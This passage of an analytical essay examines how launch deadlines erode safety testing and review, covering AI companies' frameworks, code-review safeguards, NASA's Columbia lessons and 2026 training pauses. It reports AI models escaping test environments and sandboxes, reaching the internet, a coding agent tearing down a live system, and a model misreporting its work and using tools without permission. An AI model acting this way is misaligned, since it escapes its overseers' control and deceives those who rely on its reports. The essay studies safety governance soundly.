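Companies' own safety rules could stop this kind of race if every company kept to them. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Companies revise these policies often, so this wording is a better guide to the reasoning behind such clauses than to the rules now in force.

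The argument for a clause like this is that one company's restraint achieves little once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. The race model suggests that a credible threat to match a rival's cuts in precautions could also deter the first cut. If a rival is certain to match every cut at once, cutting precautions no longer improves a team's chance of winning and only makes its own AI more dangerous.

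The clause could just as easily encourage companies to cut safeguards. Each company has to judge from outside whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has a commercial reason to judge them harshly. If two companies have similar clauses, one could relax its rules because of a mistaken judgement, which could give the other grounds to do the same. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival should slow this down, but it sets no fixed minimum, because the rival's safeguards can keep getting weaker. The clause also doesn't cover how long tests should take, so a company could shorten its tests without invoking it.

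Written rules help only if the company applies them. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (July 2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented one set of protections its framework requires. These protections are meant to catch models that behave deceptively when staff use them on a large scale. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has followed its own rules, and insiders may find it hard too. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

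OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for AI companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory for every company, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Until companies share such standards, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. In the race model, a minimum that every company has to meet removes the advantage of going below it, so no company would need a clause about its rivals.

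### Whether competition shortened the tests, and what they missed

Some tests were short, and the people doing them felt rushed. OpenAI staff confirmed the single week of testing for GPT-4o, METR described its short test of o3, and Anthropic has written about compressed schedules. The evidence that competitors were the cause is weaker because it comes mostly from anonymous sources, who may not know why the leaders chose a date. A company without rivals could also announce a launch too early and then refuse to move it. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on new models at times in 2026, so competition doesn't always decide the schedule.

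The best evidence that a short test can miss something comes from GPT-4. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were found only two months in. A one-week test might have missed them. Later testers, however, already knowing about those abilities, could have checked for them on the first day. The argument for a longer test is strongest when a model can do something new, because no fixed test for it exists yet.

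Nobody has publicly identified a danger in GPT-4o or o3 that the short tests missed and longer ones would have found. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies don't usually report what further weeks of testing would have added, and confidentiality agreements can prevent employees and outside testers from describing what they saw. Tests of any length might also miss some dangers. METR worries that future models could learn to hide bad behaviour from monitoring systems, and believes testers can't rule this out before a release without deep access to a company's internal systems.

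A company could directly measure what a short safety test misses by having its testers continue for a month after launch and publishing what they found. It would also have to publish what the testers knew on launch day, so that readers could compare the two. OpenAI already had outside testers working on GPT-4o for several weeks after its release.

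## Safeguards in the code review process

A team can agree on review rules before deadline pressure builds. Somebody may still want an exception when a launch is two days away, so it matters how easily a hurried team can bypass each rule. The table ranks seven safeguards by the strength of the evidence that they help catch defects.

| Safeguard | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Asking reviewers to focus on security | A randomised experiment with known flaws |
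| Approvals enforced by the tooling | A link between thin review and later defects in open-source projects |
| Review depth matched to risk | Incident records from one company, without a fair comparison |
| Limits on the size of a change | Indirect evidence about reading speed and complex code |
| Required self-review by authors | Old records of developers checking code they wrote themselves |
| Protected review hours | Signs that people who spend longer find more |
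| Error budgets | Practitioners' experience and opinion |

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare escaped defects with and without any of these safeguards in teams that use coding agents. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says the current solutions to review overload feel "more like experiments".

### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a safeguard that takes almost no effort. They had 150 people, most of them working software engineers, review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The researchers wrote the code and planted two security flaws in it. One wrote sensitive user data to a log file whenever the database reported an error. The other protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

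The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group received an ordinary request for a review. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a short definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same instructions as the second, plus either a general 22-item checklist or a seven-item checklist tailored to this code. The percentages below come from the published counts.

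| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the password flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a flaw. That figure is a ratio of odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed). Reviewers without the instruction found a flaw in 8 of 66 chances (12%), so their odds were 8 ÷ 58, or 0.14. Those with the instruction and no checklist did so in 44 of 82 chances (54%), so their odds were 44 ÷ 38, or 1.16. The odds therefore rose about eightfold, while the share of flaws found rose between four and five times, which is still a large improvement from an instruction of a few sentences.

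Neither checklist added a significant benefit, although both included items that pointed to the planted flaws. Some participants said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after their review. However, the groups were small. For the password flaw, the results are consistent with the tailored checklist doing anything from more than halving the odds of detection to quadrupling them, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

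The instruction suits hurried reviewers because it takes seconds to read and changes what they look for first. Reviewers who didn't receive it most often said they had missed the log flaw because they were concentrating on something else. One had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of each review, so it doesn't seem to depend on reading for longer.

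Even among people told to focus on security, though, the usual reason for missing the password flaw was not knowing enough about it. *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* describes an earlier experiment with 146 people, in which Braz, Fregnan and colleagues warned participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability. The warning helped a significant share of those who had missed it, but 60 people still didn't find it. Some of the improvement may have come from reviewing the code twice, a problem that the 2022 experiment avoided by comparing separate groups.

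The 2022 experiment had no deadline and used no AI-generated code. Only 165 of the 522 people who opened it finished, so the participants may have been more patient than most reviewers. The researchers had also removed other problems from the code, so they couldn't see whether people looking for security flaws overlook ordinary bugs, which seems quite likely when time is fixed.

Each participant saw the instruction only once. A reviewer who sees it on every pull request will probably stop noticing it, so a team might do better to show it only on code that handles passwords, payments or personal data. A hurried reviewer can also ignore the instruction without anyone's permission, and there would be no record that she had.

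### Approvals that the tooling enforces

Many teams configure their repositories to block a change from being merged until someone other than the author has approved it. The best support for this practice comes from the open-source projects that McIntosh and colleagues studied, where components tended to have more defects after release if many changes went unreviewed or reviewers participated little. Requiring approval doesn't ensure that reviewers do more than approve the change.

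*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the change. It recommends testing the gate by experiment. For example, a team could submit a harmless change without approval and see whether it merges.

Most companies need some way to skip required code review, because a fix for an outage at 3 a.m. can't wait until a reviewer is available. A team under deadline pressure can use the same exception by calling a late feature an emergency. Requiring a full review the next day would make this less attractive, at least if managers check how often each team uses the exception.

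Approving a change without reading it is even easier. The Pragmatic Engineer reports hearing of developers who simply approve a change when the AI reviewer has no real comments. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has argued that human approval of AI systems' actions is not necessarily the gold standard. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he thinks such oversight fails quickly because people's attention drifts. These are opinions, but they are consistent with the rise in approvals without comment that He and colleagues found.

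### Amazon's outages and senior sign-off

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week in March 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The worst lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders on 5 March and 120,000 in a smaller outage three days earlier (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*).

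The Financial Times saw an internal document that listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the factors in a series of incidents. That reference was deleted before managers met to discuss the outages. The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, a new rule that *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes. The Decoder called these engineers human filters for AI-generated code.

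Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. By its account, the incidents were unrelated to each other, only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the damage to its own systems, which let one person's mistake spread further than it should have.

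The reported 90-day reset covered about 335 systems that customers depend on directly, such as ordering and payment. Engineers changing them had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction". The reset and Amazon's denial are compatible if the extra approvals depended on which system an engineer was changing rather than on whether she had used AI.

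Amazon does confirm one new approval rule, which followed an earlier and much smaller outage. In December 2025, a tool for tracking cloud-computing costs went down in one region. According to Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, the company's coding agent Kiro had torn down and replaced part of a live system. Amazon blames misconfigured access permissions, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. It now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

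#### Whether senior sign-off would help

If Amazon is right about the causes, a rule about AI-written code would have prevented none of the March outages. A senior engineer might have noticed that the wiki's advice was out of date, but only if the engineer who followed it had needed approval for what she did next. Limiting how far a single mistake can spread would more directly address the cause Amazon names.

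There is a reasonable argument for having senior engineers review risky code. They often know the component well, and McIntosh and colleagues found fewer defects in components whose reviewers did. But knowing that an author is junior may not be enough to make a reviewer look harder. In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, reviewers who knew this didn't leave more comments.

Reviewers' time is the larger problem. Suppose two senior engineers have 180 minutes a day for review between them and already use 120. If the rule sends them eight more pull requests a day, they have 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, eight take 160, and the engineers fall 100 minutes further behind every day. They can let the queue grow or approve changes they have barely read, and before a launch their colleagues will push them to approve.

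The rule also depends on authors disclosing their AI use, which gives anyone in a hurry a reason to hide it. Where nearly everyone uses AI, almost every change would carry the label if authors were honest, so it would no longer help the senior engineers decide which changes need their attention.

I think such a rule would mostly lengthen senior engineers' review queues unless the company also reduced their other work. A rule limited to critical systems, like the reported reset, would take less of their time and use it where mistakes do the most harm. No published figures seem to show whether fewer defects reached production during the 90 days. If fewer did, slower releases could be part of the reason, so Amazon would need to count defects per change.

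### Matching the depth of review to the risk

A team can also give low-risk changes a quick or automated check and reserve expert review for the rest. Meta's RADAR system works this way. The changes it merged caused few incidents, but it accepted only changes that already looked safe.

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model to predict, before anyone reads them, which pull requests from coding agents would take the most review effort, measured by the number of reviews and comments. Given one high-effort pull request and one other, the model ranked the high-effort one higher about 96% of the time, or 83% in projects it hadn't seen before. The fifth of pull requests that it ranked highest included 69% of the high-effort ones.

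The model relied mainly on the size of the change and the kinds of files changed. A separate model that read only the descriptions did little better than chance. Relying on size and file type is useful under time pressure, because an author who wants a quick approval can write a reassuring description but can't easily hide that she has changed the payment code.

However, Dao and colleagues predicted review effort, and a change that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous. One wrong character in an access setting takes seconds to read and can expose every customer's data. Of the pull requests that merged within a minute, about 7% changed critical configuration files. Nobody had time to think about those changes after the agent submitted them, although the person directing the agent may have checked them first.

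A hurried team can avoid expert review by describing a risky change as routine. This is harder when fixed rules determine which changes need that review, such as a rule requiring it for every change to login, payment or access settings. But the people who write the rules can loosen them in the week before a launch.

### Limits on the size of a change

With a size limit, the tooling flags or rejects any pull request over a certain number of lines. Dao and colleagues suggest flagging any pull request from an agent that adds more than 500 lines. That limit is quite generous, because 500 lines take two and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour, and reviewers in Kemerer and Paulk's data caught most defects when they read more slowly than that.

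The evidence for limits is indirect. Faster reading is associated with more missed defects, and developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but neither study imposed limits. Most developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who had seen limits in use ranked them among the two most helpful remedies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether limits reduce missed defects.

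A single limit on pull request size is unlikely to suit every project. When Dao and colleagues tested their full model on later pull requests, size alone predicted review effort almost as well. On unfamiliar projects, however, size correctly identified which of two pull requests took more effort to review only 65% of the time.

Developers can get around a size limit by splitting the work. An agent can divide a 1,500-line change into three pieces within the limit in seconds, but the reviewer still has seven and a half hours of reading. Splitting helps her if each piece makes sense by itself, but if the pieces work only in combination, she may approve three harmless-looking changes without noticing a mistake in how they fit together.

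Limits also need exceptions, since some large rewrites can't be divided sensibly. Dao and colleagues suggest exempting changes linked to a recorded issue. That is fair to careful authors, but anyone in a hurry can get around the limit by taking a minute to record an issue.

### Self-review by authors

Some teams require developers to read their own changes and show that the code works before asking for a review. Osmani (2026) argues that developers who submit a pull request without such evidence are only passing work on to reviewers. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also chose self-review as one of the most helpful remedies. Both sources report opinions about AI-assisted work, and neither includes defect counts.

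Kemerer and Paulk's figures give some idea of what self-review can achieve. Their developers checked their own code, and the slowest reviewers found more than half of the defects. But these developers had written every line and knew what it was supposed to do. A developer who asks an agent for 500 lines first has to work out what each line is supposed to do, so her self-review may take as long as a colleague's review.

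Asking agents for a plan may also help. Dao and colleagues found that agents were less likely to abandon a pull request after human feedback if its description contained a plan. However, abandonment was rare, at 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests they checked. The agents that wrote plans may also have had clearer tasks, which could explain the difference.

Authors can get round a self-review rule more easily than almost any other, because they can tick a box without reading the change or have the agent write any required explanation. A reviewer could ask the author to explain one difficult part of the change without the agent's help. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the author has read it.

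### Protected review hours

Protected hours are times in the week when reviewers have no meetings and write no code of their own. Nobody seems to have tested whether they reduce escaped defects. The argument for them rests on two experiments without AI-generated code. Mäntylä and colleagues found that students who spent longer on a requirements review found more defects. In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, reviewers who spent longer were more likely to catch the log flaw, and those who were interrupted for longer were more likely to miss it. The results for the password flaw were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

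Giving reviewers a little more time each day can shorten the queue considerably. In the earlier example of six reviewers and 20 pull requests a day, an extra 15 minutes a day per reviewer would cut the average wait from about two days to less than one.

Deadline pressure erodes protected review hours more easily than it erodes rules built into the tooling, because nobody has to override anything to use the hours for other work. A manager can schedule a launch meeting during the review hour, or the reviewer can use it to finish her own feature. The hours would be better protected if the project schedule counted them as work, so that a team couldn't promise the same hours to a customer.

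### Error budgets

An error budget is an agreed allowance of failures. While some of it is left, the team may release new features. Once the team has spent it, new features stop and everyone works on reliability. Google's site reliability engineers made the idea well known. For a service with an availability target,

error budget = (1 − target) × length of the period

A 30-day period has 43,200 minutes, so an availability target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime. A complete six-hour outage would use more than eight months' allowance. A target of 99.99% would allow only about four minutes per 30 days.

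The budget also limits how many releases a team can make at a given level of risk. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing a 20-minute outage. A team with 100 releases a month can expect about 20 minutes of outages, well within its 43-minute budget. If coding agents raise the number to 300, the team can expect about 60 minutes and will usually have to stop releasing. To keep up that pace, it would have to cut the risk of each release to about 0.7%, perhaps by reviewing more carefully. The outages trigger the stop, so nobody has to prove that reviews have become careless.

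That argument is attractive, but I know of no controlled study that supports it. A hurried team can also get around an error budget. Leaders can waive the stop on releases for an important launch, lower the reliability target, blame an outage on a supplier so that it doesn't count, or describe a new feature as a reliability fix. Waivers are harder to grant casually if the company decides months in advance who may grant them and has to tell the whole engineering staff about each one.

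The error budget covers only measured failures that have already reached users. A change that exposes customers' data without anyone noticing can therefore leave the budget untouched for years, even though an outage can use it up within minutes.

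## Safeguards on the decision to release

A release gate is likely to withstand deadline pressure best when the person responsible for the schedule cannot waive it. Otherwise it has the same weakness as an error budget, which stops new features only until someone senior waives the stop. Suppose a manager has promised a launch on 1 June, and on 28 May the testers ask for two more weeks. If she can approve the launch herself, the testers can only try to persuade her to wait. A better arrangement is to require a signature from someone whose budget and promotion don't depend on the date, so that she has to persuade that person to approve the launch.

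AI companies have had formal release gates for only a few years. Older industries have a longer record of how such gates fail.

### A countdown at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during the launch 16 days earlier and damaged the left wing. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the foam.

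NASA wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule had no slack for unforeseen problems. In October 2002, foam hit a shuttle, but managers didn't classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have given it more urgent attention. The board thought the countdown might have begun to influence that decision. After foam hit Columbia, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and worried about how the strike would affect later launches.

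The shuttle programme could also waive its own technical requirements. It had granted more than 3,000 waivers for critical parts, and more than a third of them had not been reviewed in ten years. Its safety staff depended on the programme for funding. The board called for an independent technical authority that alone could grant waivers and would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

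Before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers outside the programme. A year later, the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to endorse the next launch, because they thought the tank could still shed dangerous pieces of foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing partly that waiting would leave later flights more rushed before the shuttle's retirement, then planned for 2010. The two officials didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight landed safely.

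Even after the reform, the head of the agency could overrule the gate, and he was accountable for the schedule as well as for safety. But the objections reached him in writing before the launch, and he had to take responsibility for rejecting them. In 2003, the engineers' worries had hardly reached senior managers. The board reconstructed people's motives after the disaster, when a missed warning looks more obvious than it did at the time, so its findings support the case for an independent gate but don't prove it.

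### How independent a checker has to be

Safety standards for industrial equipment define degrees of independence for safety assessors. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, and sorts their functions into four integrity levels. A function that works continuously must on average fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at level 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at level 4. The standard also sets how independent of the work an assessor must be to judge whether the system is safe enough.

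| Integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Another person |
| 2 | Another person, or another department in harder cases |
| 3 | Another department, or another organisation in harder cases |
| 4 | Another organisation |

Cases are harder when the design is complex or new, or when the team has little experience of similar systems. ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, comes closest to the principle about schedules. For the most hazardous functions, it requires the assessor's management, resources and release authority to be independent of the department that did the work.

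Nobody has assigned an integrity level to a language model, and a failure rate per hour would mean little for one. But by analogy, a safety team inside an AI company counts at best as a separate department, while the technology is new enough to call for an assessor from a separate organisation. The analogy has limited force because these scales reflect agreement among experienced engineers, and no controlled comparison seems to show how much safer a product becomes when its assessor works for a different company. The developer also usually pays its outside assessor and can hire a more agreeable one next time.

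### Thresholds and safety cases

AI companies set thresholds in advance so that nobody has to decide what counts as dangerous in the week of a launch. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching the threshold required stronger safeguards but didn't rule out a release, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the same month. Someone still had to judge, close to the launch, whether the safeguards were strong enough.

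A company can also rewrite its rules, and a rule it can replace within weeks doesn't constrain it very much. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable while the technology changes so quickly, and a revision can make a rule stricter.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally.

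A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. It requires a company to account for unfinished tests, which a threshold rule does not. Suppose testers planned ten experiments to see whether a model crosses a danger threshold, and they have finished six by launch day. Under a threshold rule, if none of the six found a problem, the model counts as below the threshold and can ship. A safety case that relies on all ten experiments would have four gaps, and the company would have to fill them or explain why they don't matter.

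OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The paper treats full safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably, which makes such cases harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now reviews each model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

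A deadline can also spoil a safety case, because writing one takes time. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The contractor had rushed and skimped on the work, and the independent adviser had failed to check it properly. An AI company that begins its safety case after announcing a launch date could easily make the same mistakes.

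### Who can stop the work

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders decide after its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, so the people responsible for the launch can accept the risk on everyone else's behalf. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a further check, because Delaware's attorney general obtained terms in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring that let the committee halt a release even if the company's other rules would allow it. This is fairly close to what the Columbia board wanted, since the committee doesn't run the launch schedule. But its members depend on the company's staff to tell them about problems, and no published account seems to describe the committee blocking a launch.

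When an automated monitor at OpenAI detects worrying activity in a training run or an evaluation, it alerts safety, security and research teams. They have to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, Fortune (2026) reported in August. This is a better default than the one at most release gates, where a launch goes ahead unless somebody establishes a problem in time.

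The monitor may take up to 30 minutes to send an alert, and a total of an hour can pass before anyone has to act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central control system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, so nearly all the delay comes before the order. A researcher facing a deadline also has a reason to call an alert false, so it is important that safety and security staff receive the alert too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that they do.

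### Time for evaluators and protection for staff

Outside testers can't block a launch unless a law or contract gives them that power, but a guaranteed testing period would at least stop a company from leaving them too little time to test. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, commit to using qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to giving them adequate time. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, because a company in a hurry can argue about what "adequate" means. If the minimum were 20 working days, for example, the week OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o would have been too short, and METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would have been just long enough.

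A minimum testing period should begin when testers receive the version the company means to release. Otherwise, a company could hand over an early checkpoint and keep changing the model during the testing period. A fixed minimum can also become the usual period, even when a model has new abilities and needs three months of testing.

Another way to protect testing time is to keep evaluators at the company permanently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he leads, has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access much like an employee's. They can start learning how the company works before there is a new model to test. He wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company, along with tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the US government's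 review of new models was voluntary as of August, and the government hadn't published the details.

Employees can see a rushed test when outsiders can't, but they need a safe way to report it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after journalists exposed them. California's 2026 law forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic has its own policy on retaliation and on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

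The special protection in the California law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, although other state law protects any employee who reports a crime or a legal violation. The special protection also may not cover complaints about too little testing time. A tester who says that one week was too short may not have reason to believe that the model is dangerous, because she didn't have time to find out. She would have a stronger case if the company had published a minimum testing period and then ignored it, because breaking its published framework is itself a violation.

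### Four decisions to slow down in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions that cost them time. The table shows what is publicly known about each.

| Decision | Who decided | Rule | Known cost | Could the company have gone ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September | OpenAI | Its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security | Two weeks without some training, then 11 days without the most capable models | Yes |
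| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Its own standards for alignment tests | The planned October launch | Yes, unless the board's safety committee objected |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November | Anthropic | A new, higher standard for alignment and security | At least six weeks, and over 100 technical staff moved to other work | Yes |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research, November | Anthropic | A voluntary experiment | Two weeks' use of each new model for that research | Yes |

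No outside body ordered any of these delays, and the companies have published little about who had the final say.

#### OpenAI's training pauses

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked. The second measure is more demanding because a two-week pause can end before the problem is fixed.

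The August measures weren't enough. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October and now trains frontier models with no live internet connection. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published later in October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated.

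This is some of the best available evidence that taking extra time can uncover real faults. Besides the delay, the added monitoring creates an ongoing need for about 20% more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

#### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest of the four to a test of a release gate under a deadline. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company cancelled the launch when it was days or weeks away. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, sometimes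 using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The release gate worked, although OpenAI's leaders could apparently have launched the model if the board's committee had said nothing. That counts against the strongest form of the principle, which predicts that a gate the company can waive will fail when a launch is near. A comparison with the previous model may have helped, because it's easier to defend a delay with a worse score than with an estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

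The pressure to launch may also have been weaker than usual. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so customers already had new models (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. After a summer of publicised incidents, releasing a model that deceived its users could have harmed OpenAI more than missing a launch date. The same gate might not stop a release at a company with an ageing product and a rival's launch a week away.

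#### Anthropic's later start and 14-day wait

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to areas such as alignment. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

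Amodei announced the pause on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading following a record $81 billion public offering. The shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's price is weak evidence of the eventual cost, but it suggests that executives may overestimate how much investors object to a delay.

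Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its leaders decided on both this pause and the later training run, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have made the decisions there. These cases show that leaders can slow down when they want to, but not what happens when testers want to stop and leaders want to launch, which is the situation that testers' independence is meant for. The known cases are also a biased sample, since a company that waived a gate to meet a launch date would have no reason to announce it.

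Discussing that summer's pauses, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls and should use the extra time to build them.

### Whether a delay gives rivals the lead

A careful company that delays may let a less careful one get ahead. Amodei takes this risk seriously, and rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a 13-week lead.

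In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead makes the world safer only because the leader can use it to take precautions. If a company never does so for fear of losing its lead, being ahead doesn't improve safety. A delay also does a company less harm if its rivals slow down at the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the autumn of 2026, though not under any common rule.

Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company's responsible practices pressure others to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that its racing encourages others to race. He thinks the example isn't worth that if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. Mandatory rules would avoid part of the problem, but they wouldn't apply to companies in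 other countries.

### How little six weeks may change

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, questioned how much Anthropic's delay slows anything down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
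| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's rapid advance | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's rapid advance | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

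In the model, a 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime and the delayed run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and the estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain.

The estimate is a fair objection to the claim that the delay slows AI much, but it doesn't measure whether the delay served the purpose Anthropic gave for it. If six weeks of work make it harder to steal the model's weights, or produce a model that deceives people less, the delay has been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing which security and alignment problems it fixed before January.

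The waiting period causes more delay because it applies to every new model. An AI that helps design its successor speeds up research, and each wait delays that help. It also gives evaluators two weeks before the model starts improving the next one. However, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it covers every small improvement. A hurried company could release many small upgrades and claim that none is significant, much as a developer can split a large pull request to stay under a size limit.

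### When outsiders hold the power to block

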